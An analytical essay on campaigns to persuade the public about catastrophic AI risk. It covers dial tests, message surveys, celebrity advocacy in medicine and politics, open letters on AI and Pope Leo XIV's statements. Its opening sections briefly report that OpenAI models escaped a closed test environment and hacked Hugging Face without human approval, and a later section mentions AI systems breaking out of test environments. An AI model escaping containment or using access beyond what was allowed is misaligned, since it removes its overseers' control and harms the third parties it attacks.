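Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to find out what would make catastrophic risk believable. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women separately. In the first round, in late July 2026, the script said people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about the dangers. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

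Meanwhile, details were emerging of a test in which OpenAI's models escaped a supposedly closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. *The Impact*, a newsletter from the political consultancy MF Strategies, stressed that no human had approved any of it. Representative Greg Casar and other lawmakers responded by calling for compulsory independent safety tests and disclosure of such incidents.

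For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the hack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, including to conservatives. Birkland's theory of focusing events would predict something like this, since the incident revealed the possibility of greater harm. But these participants learned of the hack from a researcher's script, weeks after it happened.

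The groups cannot show that describing an incident persuades people more than changing the messenger, because Engagious changed both between rounds. It also rewrote other parts of the script, dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber, adding one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the dangers sound like science fiction. Each round had different participants, and Engagious does not report how many. Conservatives may have distrusted the three executives, or they may have wanted an example and would have dismissed an abstract warning from anyone. Engagious could have tested these explanations by having Musk describe the hack to one group and an unnamed narrator describe it to another.

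In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script, including government testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives remained suspicious of "more regulation" in general. The support for specific policies could make finding persuasive messengers less urgent.

### Jobs and children against extinction

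In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. They had written three messages on each of six themes and named no speaker, so only the message varied. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. A message therefore came up about three times per respondent (15 × 4 ÷ 18 = 3.3), or about 3,500 times in all.

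The method forces people to choose, so they can't give everything a high rating, as survey respondents often do. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which varied least between individual wordings. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with older people and Trump voters. Inequality and mental health did worse, though the low mental health score was largely due to one unpopular message about an AI therapist. Extinction came last of the six topics overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

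These scores are relative, which limits what campaigners can learn from them. Someone who finds all 18 messages alarming still has to call some of them the least compelling. The extinction messages could have made people more willing to act than no message would have, but the survey had no group without messages for comparison. It also asked people to judge what would move them to sign a petition or contact a representative. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the subject with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The most popular theme may therefore not produce the most action.

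Another reason for caution is that people's ratings of an argument can be a poor guide to its effect on them. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal set of polls by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. About 570 people estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments and then estimated it again. One argument was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates.

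In the first AI Impacts poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split this lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time. A second poll, of 500 people, left out the counterarguments. In that poll, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it (roughly 100 people against 75), a gap that would arise by chance about 6% of the time. So the arguments seemed to lower estimates when shown with counterarguments, and had little effect on their own. The polls took place at different times with different people, so the counterarguments aren't certain to be the cause of the difference. Still, a campaign that tests its video on viewers who hear no reply will probably overestimate the video's effect in public, where opponents do reply.

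The argument from expert opinion did worst, but no expert delivered it, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to hearing from Hinton or Bengio directly. The argument mentioned experts who put the probability of extinction at about 5%, while respondents' own estimates averaged 24%. A commenter on the results suggested that some respondents may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure.

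### Before and after a video or a talk

The earliest tests of warnings about AI measured people's opinions before and after they saw a warning. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, with a different article or video in each. On average, participants' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

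No control group saw unrelated material, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from the warnings. Participants could easily guess what the researchers were interested in, and answers to a question like this change anyway. In the main AI Impacts poll, over a third of respondents changed their estimate within a few minutes, almost as many downwards as upwards.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. It suggested that trusted outlets work better, but the results support this only loosely. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Time* article raised estimates by 11 percentage points, while another *Time* article, by different authors, raised them by only about 4. A Fox News video did about as well as the piece from *The Economist*.

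There were 50 people per item, and the items differed in outlet, speaker and content all at once, which makes the effects of each hard to separate. Readers of the first study had already met this problem when explaining the success of a CNN clip. One credited Stephen Hawking's reputation as a genius, another credited the smooth speaking of the author James Barrat, who also appeared in the clip, and the data don't show which reader was right.

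Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the same design at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered Greg Kestin's questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people said they had known about the subject beforehand:

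| Previous knowledge | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This fits Thane Ruthenis's claim that newcomers are the easiest to persuade, but the support is thin because the table shows 15 people with a little knowledge and only two experts who changed their minds. Everyone had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their starting estimates were far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Another 40 people filled in the first survey but not the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the average change is too high. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study.

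The audience grew more worried after hearing counterarguments, the opposite of what happened in the first AI Impacts poll. This is most likely because Soares was there to answer them, though a sympathetic audience could also explain it. If his answers made the difference, a celebrity who can only read a script would be a weak choice for a debate. Kestin and Soares didn't vary the speaker or the argument, so we can't tell from their survey how the same audience would have responded to an actor, or to Soares on a different subject.

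### Which messenger effects remain untested

Of these studies, only Brodeur and colleagues' changed the source while keeping the words almost the same. It compared a scientific source with a news source for short texts about energy and found almost no difference. None of the studies isolated the effect of a pope, a senator, an executive or a film star, or compared two messengers who gave the same warning about extinction. None of the experiments on lawmakers and AI changed the sender.

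This gap is partly a matter of organisation. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that AI safety has no equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British body that studies audiences and trains trusted messengers to speak to them. The experiment would not be difficult. Toscano and Stone could have tested the Pope's influence by adding names to the quotations for a random half of their respondents.

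### How to test a celebrity's effect

Researchers could help a campaign test whether a film star makes people care more about AI than an unknown person would. They could write a statement of about 150 words and recruit a film star, an AI scientist and a member of the public to sign it. Three groups of participants would read the same statement, each with a different signatory's name, photograph and short description. Since all three people really had signed, the researchers would not be deceiving participants. A fourth group would read something unrelated to AI, to show whether the statement had any effect.

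To see whether any effect lasted, the researchers would ask everyone two weeks later to choose the three issues they most wanted their representative in Congress to deal with. The main result would be the share of each group that chose AI.

The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that choose AI in the two groups under comparison. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 50% choose AI after seeing the member of the public's name and 55% after seeing the film star's, then:

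n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

Four groups would need about 6,240 people in total at the end of the study. If a fifth of participants drop out during the two weeks, the study would need to start with 7,800. Shares near 50% require the largest samples. If the star raised the share from 10% to 15%, about 680 people per group would be enough. With about 430 people per group, as Brodeur and colleagues had, a study could reliably detect only differences of at least nine or ten points when shares are near 50%.

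Testing a single film star would show only that star's effect. It would be better to recruit perhaps 20 celebrities with different kinds of fans and different political reputations, and show each participant in the celebrity group one of them at random. The researchers should also ask participants how much they trust independent scientists, to test Leicht's fear that an unpopular advocate damages the experts' credibility.

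Testing whether celebrities suit some messages better than others takes four times as many people as comparing a star with an unknown person, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. For example, detecting whether a star's advantage is five points larger for a statement about jobs than for one about extinction requires four groups of about 3,100 people each.

All of this measures persuasion among people who have to read the statement. The main argument for celebrities is that they reach people who would otherwise scroll past. To test that, researchers could put a video by either the star or the unknown person into a realistic social media feed and let participants ignore it. The results would include everyone, even those who never clicked. Suppose 30% watch the star and 10% watch the unknown person, and either video persuades a tenth of its viewers to choose AI. The star's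 video would persuade 3% of its group and the other video 1%, even though the two are equally persuasive to people who watch them. If about half of each group chose AI, detecting that two-point difference would take almost 9,800 people per group.

For lawmakers, the obvious approach is to repeat Schiff and Schiff's experiment, sending each office the same email with one of two signatures. State legislatures have enough members for researchers to detect a five-point difference in response rates. In Congress, with 535 members split into two groups, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points, and even that result would be compromised if members compared emails.

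## What celebrity advocacy did in other fields

Nobody has isolated a film star's effect on opinions about AI, so the closest evidence comes from elections, medicine and climate change. Researchers in those fields could count votes, medical tests and searches, which is more reliable than asking people whether a celebrity influenced them.

### Winfrey's endorsement of Obama

On 1 May 2007 Oprah Winfrey, whose talk show had about 8 million viewers a day, endorsed Barack Obama for the Democratic presidential nomination. Many of her fans might have voted for him anyway, so Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, needed a measure of her popularity unrelated to him. They used her magazine's 2005 sales per adult in each county, from a year before she had any public connection with Obama.

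If the endorsement worked, Obama should have done better in counties with many readers than in similar counties with few. Garthwaite and Moore compared 2,610 counties in 45 states, allowing for race, sex, age, income, education and other characteristics. They compared counties only within the same state, because states voted at different times and under different rules. In states with ordinary primaries, 10% higher circulation was associated with a 0.34 percentage point higher vote share for Obama.

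Garthwaite and Moore then estimated that Winfrey's endorsement gained Obama 1,015,559 votes, or about 3% of those cast, with a margin of error from about 423,000 to 1.6 million. Even the lowest figure exceeds his lead over Hillary Clinton in these states, which was 278,966 votes. However, delegates rather than total votes decide the nomination, so this doesn't prove that Winfrey won it for him. In a CBS News interview, Moore put less emphasis on the exact number than on the relationship between circulation and votes.

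The estimate would be wrong if the magazine's readers already liked Obama for reasons that don't show up in census data. Garthwaite and Moore looked for signs of this in his 2004 Senate primary in Illinois and found none. But Illinois has only 102 counties, and the result was too imprecise to rule out an existing preference several times as large as the 2008 estimate.

Other magazines provide a better check. Obama did worse in counties where many people read *Self*, whose readers resemble those of Winfrey's magazine, and allowing for this increased the estimated effect of her endorsement. Garthwaite and Moore also compared donations in the same counties before and after the endorsement, and the results support their finding. Among the 300 largest counties, the quarter with the highest circulation of Winfrey's magazine gained about 0.28 more Obama donors a week than the rest. That is a tiny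 number, though it excludes anyone who gave less than $200.

The turnout result is harder to believe. Using the same method, Garthwaite and Moore estimate that Winfrey brought out 2.2 million additional voters, more than twice the number of votes she supposedly gained for Obama. They suggest that fans brought their families along, or that the endorsement reminded people that voting matters. But the counties with many readers may have been more excited about the 2008 contest, which could also explain some of Obama's extra votes.

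Even if the estimate is right, few celebrities could have as large an effect. Garthwaite and Moore think it is probably an upper limit, because Winfrey was exceptionally popular and had never endorsed a candidate before. KQED describes a 2010 North Carolina State University report that found endorsements by George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help candidates.

The effect of an endorsement also depends on the type of election. Obama and Clinton had similar policies, so a Democrat could follow Winfrey without compromising on policy. When Winfrey endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, Garthwaite said in Northwestern University's *Northwestern expert assesses impact of Oprah's DNC appearance, celebrity endorsement* that the 2008 choice had been more about the people than their policies. An endorsement can backfire across party lines. Garthwaite and Moore cite a field experiment in Pennsylvania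 in which Republicans became less likely to vote for two Democrats after hearing that a liberal group had endorsed them, as Zaller's account of elite cues would predict.

### Medical tests after Jolie and Couric

In May 2013 Angelina Jolie wrote in *The New York Times* that she had had a preventive double mastectomy because she carried a BRCA1 gene mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. *Do celebrity endorsements matter?* (Desai and Jena, 2016) used insurance records for 9.5 million American women to see how many then had a BRCA test.

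The daily rate rose from 0.71 tests per 100,000 women in the 15 working days before the article to 1.13 in the 15 working days after it. To account for seasonal changes, Desai and Jena used the same weeks of 2012, when the rate fell from 0.58 to 0.55. The estimated effect of the article is therefore (1.13 − 0.71) − (0.55 − 0.58) = 0.45 tests per 100,000 women a day, a rise of 64%.

Such a short period makes it easier to isolate Jolie's influence. On 13 June 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled against a company's patents on the BRCA genes, and competitors began selling tests, so studies that follow women for years have trouble separating her influence from the effects of that ruling.

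It is less clear whether the women who responded were at high risk. Fox News' *Did women foolishly follow Angelina Jolie into BRCA cancer gene testing?* reports that 10% of women tested before Jolie's article had a mastectomy within 60 days, compared with 7% of those tested afterwards. If 100 women were tested in a given period before the article and 164 in an equal period afterwards, about 10 of the earlier women and 11 or 12 of the later ones would have surgery, so the 64 additional women would account for only one or two operations.

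Critics objected that 60 days is too short for such a decision. Jena agreed that it might be, but replied that the rates within 90 and 180 days had also fallen. He thought most of the additional tests had probably been negative. The figures suggest that many of the additional women were at lower risk, but they don't show that the tests were wasted. A negative test can still be useful to a worried woman, and a woman with a positive one may choose regular scans over surgery.

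In *Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US*, Liede, Cai and colleagues (2018) reached a different conclusion from the same insurance database. They followed women until 2016 and left out those who already had breast or ovarian cancer, whose operations were treatment rather than prevention. The rate of preventive mastectomies grew by 0.2% a month before Jolie's article and by 0.9% a month after it. When they also left out women with very early breast tumours, the change in growth was no longer statistically significant. Some of the researchers worked for the drug company Amgen.

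In Britain, the response seems to have been better targeted. Evans, Barwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Angelina Jolie effect*, collected figures from 21 clinics that see women with a family history of breast cancer. Referrals in June and July 2013 were almost two and a half times those of a year earlier, and in November and December they were still 32% higher. Referrals were already 17% above the previous year before Jolie's article, so not all of the increase was due to her. In Manchester, about two thirds of the women referred met the clinic's criteria, a similar share to previous years. British family doctors decide whom to refer, so they may have reassured many low-risk women who do not appear in these figures.

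Another British case gives clearer evidence that a celebrity can reach the right people. Jade Goody, a reality television star, died of cervical cancer in March 2009, aged 27. Evans and colleagues cite research showing that more than 400,000 additional women in England had cervical screening around the time of her diagnosis and death. Among those aged 25 to 49, 82,000 had gone at least five years without a test, while only 7,500 came back early. *The impact of Jade Goody's diagnosis and death* (Lancucki, Sasieni and colleagues, 2012) notes that the share of women up to date with screening, which had long been declining, remained higher the following year.

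In March 2000, the American television presenter Katie Couric had a colonoscopy live on air as part of a week of programmes about colon cancer, which had killed her husband at 42. Cram, Fendrick and colleagues (2003), in *The impact of a celebrity promotional campaign*, examined records from 400 doctors who perform the procedure. The doctors' average rose from 15.0 colonoscopies a month to 18.1, and the rate stayed higher for nine months. In a separate group of 44,000 people covered by one health insurer, the monthly rate rose from 1.3 to 1.8 per 1,000.

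Cram and colleagues had no comparison group of people who had missed the programmes, so something else that spring could have contributed. Still, people seem to have copied the specific thing they saw Couric do, rather than become more enthusiastic about screening in general. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Celebrity spokespersons can have a substantial impact on cancer screening rates* reports that breast and prostate screening did not increase among the same insurer's members.

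### DiCaprio's Oscar speech

When Leonardo DiCaprio accepted an Oscar on 28 February 2016, he told 34.5 million live viewers that climate change was real and urgent, and asked them to support leaders who would act on it. In *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy*, Leas, Althouse and colleagues (2016) used past data to forecast how many tweets and Google searches about climate change there would have been without the speech.

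Tweets about climate change were 636% above the forecast that day. Searches for "climate change" were 261% above it, falling to 78% the next day and 39% after four days. Searches for "hottest year", a phrase from the speech, also rose, but searches for related subjects that DiCaprio hadn't mentioned, including electric cars and a carbon tax, did not.

Leas and colleagues point out that DiCaprio's speech raised tweets 3.2 times as much as an average day of the 2015 United Nations climate conference. But the conference probably produced more discussion overall, because it lasted 13 days, with tweets about 200% above normal on average. That adds up to about 26 normal days' worth of additional tweets, compared with about six on the day of the speech.

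Counts of tweets and searches also don't show how much of the message people took in. *How endorser attributes influence conservation communication* describes an eye-tracking study in which people looked longer at environmental advertisements with celebrities in them, though they may have been looking at the celebrity rather than the message. It also describes a study in which celebrities made a conservation campaign's message harder to recall.

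DiCaprio's speech was also unusual in getting so much attention. Trevor Thrall and colleagues found in *Star Power* (2008) that most celebrity advocacy earns little news coverage. People can hear about a cause without the news, so Markham (2014) goes too far in *Celebrity Advocacy and Public Engagement* by taking this evidence to suggest fairly strongly that celebrity advocacy does not work. Tweets reached a record after the Oscars, but Leas and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in news coverage. Their news estimate was so imprecise that coverage could have more than tripled or not risen at all.

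### Films without a campaign

*The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, drew about 100 million viewers when ABC broadcast it in November 1983. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University interviewed Americans shortly before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions on nuclear policy.

The film may have mattered more to President Ronald Reagan, who saw it a month early and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. But he already disliked nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had a new leader by then, so nobody can say how much the film contributed.

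Films can teach people about a subject without arguing for anything. Fernández‐Bellon and Kane (2019), in *Natural history films raise species awareness*, found that the BBC series *Planet Earth 2* led viewers to look up the animals it showed, although conservation was not an explicit theme. The series generated a similar amount of interest to conservation campaigns. As with DiCaprio's speech, this is evidence of curiosity, not of support for a policy.

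### Politicians who think the public is listening

A celebrity might influence politicians even if the public ignores the message. For *Signifying the public*, Dan Brockington and Spensor Henson ran surveys of 1,111 and 1,999 people in Britain, held nine focus groups and interviewed people who work with celebrities on behalf of charities. They concluded that celebrity advocacy is not especially popular, but that people widely believe it is.

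In a summary of the research, Brockington says only about 20% of people spent more than five minutes a week reading or talking about celebrities. Those most interested in celebrities tended to be least interested in the good causes celebrities supported. Yet 74% thought other people gave celebrities more attention than they themselves did, and only 3% thought others gave less.

The 74% figure could be accurate, though Brockington calls it impossible. If a quarter of the population follows celebrities avidly, the other three quarters can correctly say they pay less attention than average. Still, Americans showed a similar pattern in a 2007 Pew poll that Garthwaite and Moore cite. In it, 69% said Winfrey's endorsement would not affect their own vote, while 60% thought it would help Obama.

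Politicians may share this belief. Campaigners told Brockington that bringing a celebrity got them a meeting with a senior politician or chief of staff instead of a junior assistant, and could help secure a congressional hearing. He also quotes a report by Brendan Cox, based on more than 300 interviews, which found celebrities especially useful to short campaigns that "want to simulate mass public support". This evidence comes largely from people whose job is to arrange such meetings, and it concerns access, not changed votes. A senator who meets a singer because she seems to speak for millions may lose interest if nobody phones the office afterwards.

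The footballer Marcus Rashford, whom Street (2024) discusses, came closer to changing a policy directly. In June 2020 he asked the British government to keep paying for poor children's meals over the summer holidays. The government had refused to do this, but it reversed its decision within two days of his open letter. Rashford had relied on free school meals as a child, and he was asking for a short extension of an existing scheme. The government was also under pressure from opposition politicians, who were about to force a debate on the subject.

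### Comparing the effects

The largest percentage changes came from acts that took little effort:

| Celebrity | Act | Change | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winfrey | Buying *Anna Karenina* | 54 times as many copies | 12 weeks after she chose it for her book club |
| DiCaprio | Searching for "climate change" | 261% rise | Same day; 39% after four days |
| Jolie | BRCA test in the US | 64% rise | First 15 working days |
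| Couric | Colonoscopy | 21% rise | Rate stayed higher for nine months |
| Winfrey | Voting for Obama | About 3% of all votes | 8 to 13 months after the endorsement |

Winfrey's recommendation multiplied sales of *Anna Karenina* by 54, but her endorsement of Obama moved only about one primary vote in 33. The comparison isn't exact, because hardly anyone was buying the novel beforehand, while Obama already had millions of supporters.

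A large percentage increase can also come from few people. The rise in BRCA testing was about one extra test per 15,000 women over the 15 days. Searches for "climate change" and "global warming" after DiCaprio's speech totalled about 321,000, fewer than one for every hundred live viewers. Winfrey's effect on the vote is the smallest percentage in the table, but it involved a much larger share of the people who could have responded.

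The longest-lasting effects were in medicine. Couric's campaign ran for a week, while newspapers and broadcasters kept covering Jolie and Goody for weeks or months. Winfrey also had more than one chance to influence voters, since she appeared at rallies with Obama in December 2007. A single speech or signature is more like DiCaprio's appearance, after which searches were falling by the next day.

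These results are probably all better than typical, because researchers tend to study celebrities whose advocacy attracted attention rather than those who went unnoticed. The low news coverage that Thrall and colleagues found is a better guide to what a campaign should expect from an ordinary celebrity.

### What carries over to AI

Jolie's readers could ask a doctor for a test, and Winfrey's fans could vote in an election that was happening anyway. Someone who hears an actor warn about superintelligence has no such obvious next step. They could phone their representative, but they may not know what to ask for. They also gain little by calling, because they would benefit from a safer AI industry whether or not they called.

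The medical cases also had the advantage that a doctor could correct a patient's mistakes. Evans and colleagues cite a survey in which three quarters of Americans knew about Jolie's surgery but fewer than 10% knew enough to interpret her risk of cancer. A woman who misunderstood the article could still get good advice at the clinic, while a voter who misunderstands a celebrity's warning about AI may never speak to anyone who can correct the mistake.

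Doctors also largely agreed about who should have a BRCA test or a colonoscopy, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, and campaigners disagree about the remedy. Jolie and Couric had personal experience of the danger, which an actor worried about superintelligence lacks.

Some AI campaigns resemble the successful cases. A local vote on a data centre gives people a simple choice on a fixed date, as does a primary between two candidates if one is more willing to regulate AI. Winfrey's example is therefore more encouraging for a group that wants to elect someone than for one that wants to convince the public of the risk of extinction. The searches after DiCaprio's speech suggest that a celebrity who supports a bill in Congress should mention it by name.

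Researchers could adapt Garthwaite and Moore's method to test this. Suppose a country singer asks fans to phone their representatives before a vote on compulsory safety tests for AI models. If the singer's request prompted the calls, they should rise most in the districts where the singer sold the most concert tickets the year before. An equal rise everywhere would more likely be due to news about the vote. Researchers could then compare how representatives from those districts voted to see whether the calls mattered, although with one singer and one vote the answer would be very uncertain.

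## Cases: open letters, declarations and a resignation

Famous people have mostly entered the debate about AI by signing open letters. These are hard to evaluate because all the names appear at once, so nobody can tell what a letter would have achieved without the actors or the scientists. The order of events helps a little, and so do comparisons between letters with different signers or demands.

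### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. The letter also called for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm caused by AI. It received 31,810 signatures.

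None of the major AI companies paused, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*. The letter's longer-term proposals did somewhat better. That October, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. But his officials were already working on AI policy before the letter appeared, and Trump later revoked the order, so the signers can claim little lasting credit.

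The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the second statement on 30 May. The statement's single sentence called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no pause and no law, which made it easier to sign. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers hoped to bring the danger further into the Overton window. The three company heads were probably the most useful signers for that purpose, because a politician who repeated the warning could point out that the people building the technology agreed.

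Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement may have helped Sunak to defend a summit about extreme risks, but he might well have held one without it. His government had announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April, and he had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, which gave the three executives a chance to make their case to him before they made it publicly.

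### Hollywood and SB 1047

In September 2024, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry urged Governor Gavin Newsom of California to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against disasters such as mass casualties. The group, which called itself Artists 4 Safe AI in its letter, included the director J. J. Abrams, the actor Jane Fonda and the television producer Shonda Rhimes. Newsom vetoed the bill five days after the letter.

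The letter came late, a week after Newsom had said publicly that he worried about the bill's chilling effect. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already opposed the bill for some time. In his veto message, Newsom argued that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, an objection that the film stars' support did not address.

Newsom did listen to performers on other matters. On 17 September he signed two bills, both backed by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, that restrict using AI to copy an actor's voice or likeness. AI companies had much less to lose from those bills, so the comparison is not a fair test of Hollywood's influence. Still, the actors knew more than the governor about having their faces copied, but not about catastrophic risk.

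### The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence

A far more varied group signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it would be developed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

Both conditions must hold, so either public opposition or scientists' doubts alone could keep the ban in place. Bengio defended the public's role, saying that people needed "a much stronger say" in decisions about their future (Fortune, 2025). But the statement sets no threshold for either condition and names nobody to judge whether they have been met.

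In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence for now, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Of all respondents, 34% wanted confirmation that it was safe and controllable first, and 30% wanted nobody ever to build it. If the second group never changed their minds, support could not rise above 70%, and the statement sets no threshold for whether that would count as strong support.

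Dean Ball, who feared that a ban would need an all-powerful global body, also objected to the conditions. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply opposed superintelligence for ever. He couldn't see how research would continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had thought the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. One of Zvi's readers doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

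The signers also described the text in different ways. It uses the word "prohibition", but Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

### What each group of signers added

The scientists were the only signers with special authority on the first condition. But Hinton and Bengio had already signed the extinction statement, so informed readers learned little from seeing their names. Hardin also lists Nobel laureates from other fields, including the physicist Frank Wilczek and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. Acemoğlu has studied how technology affects work, but Wilczek's Nobel prize in physics is not evidence that he knows how to control an AI system.

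The heads of the leading Western AI companies, whose support had been so useful in 2023, did not sign the October 2025 superintelligence statement. Max Tegmark told CBS News that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found only 15 signers among the current staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of them company leaders. The exception was Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company z.AI. His signature is weak evidence against the claim that no Chinese developer would consider restraint, though he risked little by supporting a ban that no government was about to impose.

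Prince Harry, Meghan and the entertainers added publicity. CBS News opened its report with the couple, and Transformer put Meghan first in its headline. The Future of Life Institute promoted its coverage from Fox, CNBC, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and others. Some of this coverage was probably the same article republished, since the CBS report closely follows O'Brien's for the Associated Press. A list of scientists alone would probably have received less coverage, but the 2023 letters were also widely reported without royal signatories.

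Some of the entertainers were closer to the AI industry than others. Joseph Gordon-Levitt is married to Tasha McCauley, who served on OpenAI's board until the upheaval of 2023, so he may have known more about the company than most actors. The musician will.i.am has embraced AI in his own work. This may have made him more convincing to people who use AI and would ignore a celebrity who disliked all of it, but nobody has measured this.

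The signatures of Steve Bannon and Susan Rice were meant to show that the issue was not partisan. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, may have been a better choice for reaching the White House, as he was one of President Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. The administration still did not soften. Zvi notes that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the text as a "Stop AI" letter. Conservative signers may still have influenced conservative voters, but that effect would take longer to appear.

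Religious signers could reach congregations as well as politicians. Moore and another evangelical leader, Walter Kim, argued for using AI to relieve suffering but against building machines that nobody could control. Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, linked the statement to the Catholic Church without committing the Pope to it.

Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, also signed, as did several British and European parliamentarians. Their names were less useful for headlines than Prince Harry's, but campaigners can ask Beyer to introduce a bill.

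The statement gained signatures for months. It had 32,214 when Zvi wrote about it, the Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000, and the institute's website eventually listed 134,015, over four times the total for the pause letter. Anyone can sign online, so the growth is evidence of enthusiasm among people who already cared enough to find the page.

No leading company gave up its plans. Eleven months after the statement, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a superintelligence ban in Congress. The statement may have made the idea more familiar to them, but other events in the meantime may also have influenced the bill. Sanders had visited Yudkowsky and Soares, and AI systems had broken out of test environments. The signers can claim some of the credit for the bill, but the celebrities among them account for only part of that, and how large a part is unknown.

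### Pope Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV spoke about AI soon after his election in May 2025, five months before the Statement on Superintelligence, so campaigners did not have to recruit him. He explained that he had chosen his name because Leo XIII had addressed the social effects of the industrial revolution. The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’* quotes him comparing that period with the challenges AI now poses for "human dignity, justice, and labor".

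The pope published his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal document, on 25 May 2026. In it he called for strong regulation and independent oversight of AI. According to PBS, he also ruled out leaving irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems, which put him at odds with a US administration that was deregulating the technology.

NTD's *Pope Says Slower Pace of Developing AI Might Be Needed* (2026) quotes a passage in which Leo defends "even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI". Wysocki's *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (2026) points out that Leo had been talking about a pause long before other people began calling for one that September. But the passage is about adopting AI more slowly, so a campaigner who cited it in support of a ban on superintelligence research would be stretching its meaning.

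In August, Pope Leo XIV told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). On 2 December, he urged Nobel Peace laureates to help make AI "an instrument of peace" (Catholic Standard, *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*).

The Pope's most specific request came on 30 October, at a Vatican meeting co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute. According to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), he said that the ethical principles were already known but the world lacked institutions to apply them. He wanted independent oversight, and ways for people to challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. This addresses a gap in the 2025 statement, which did not specify who would judge whether its conditions had been met.

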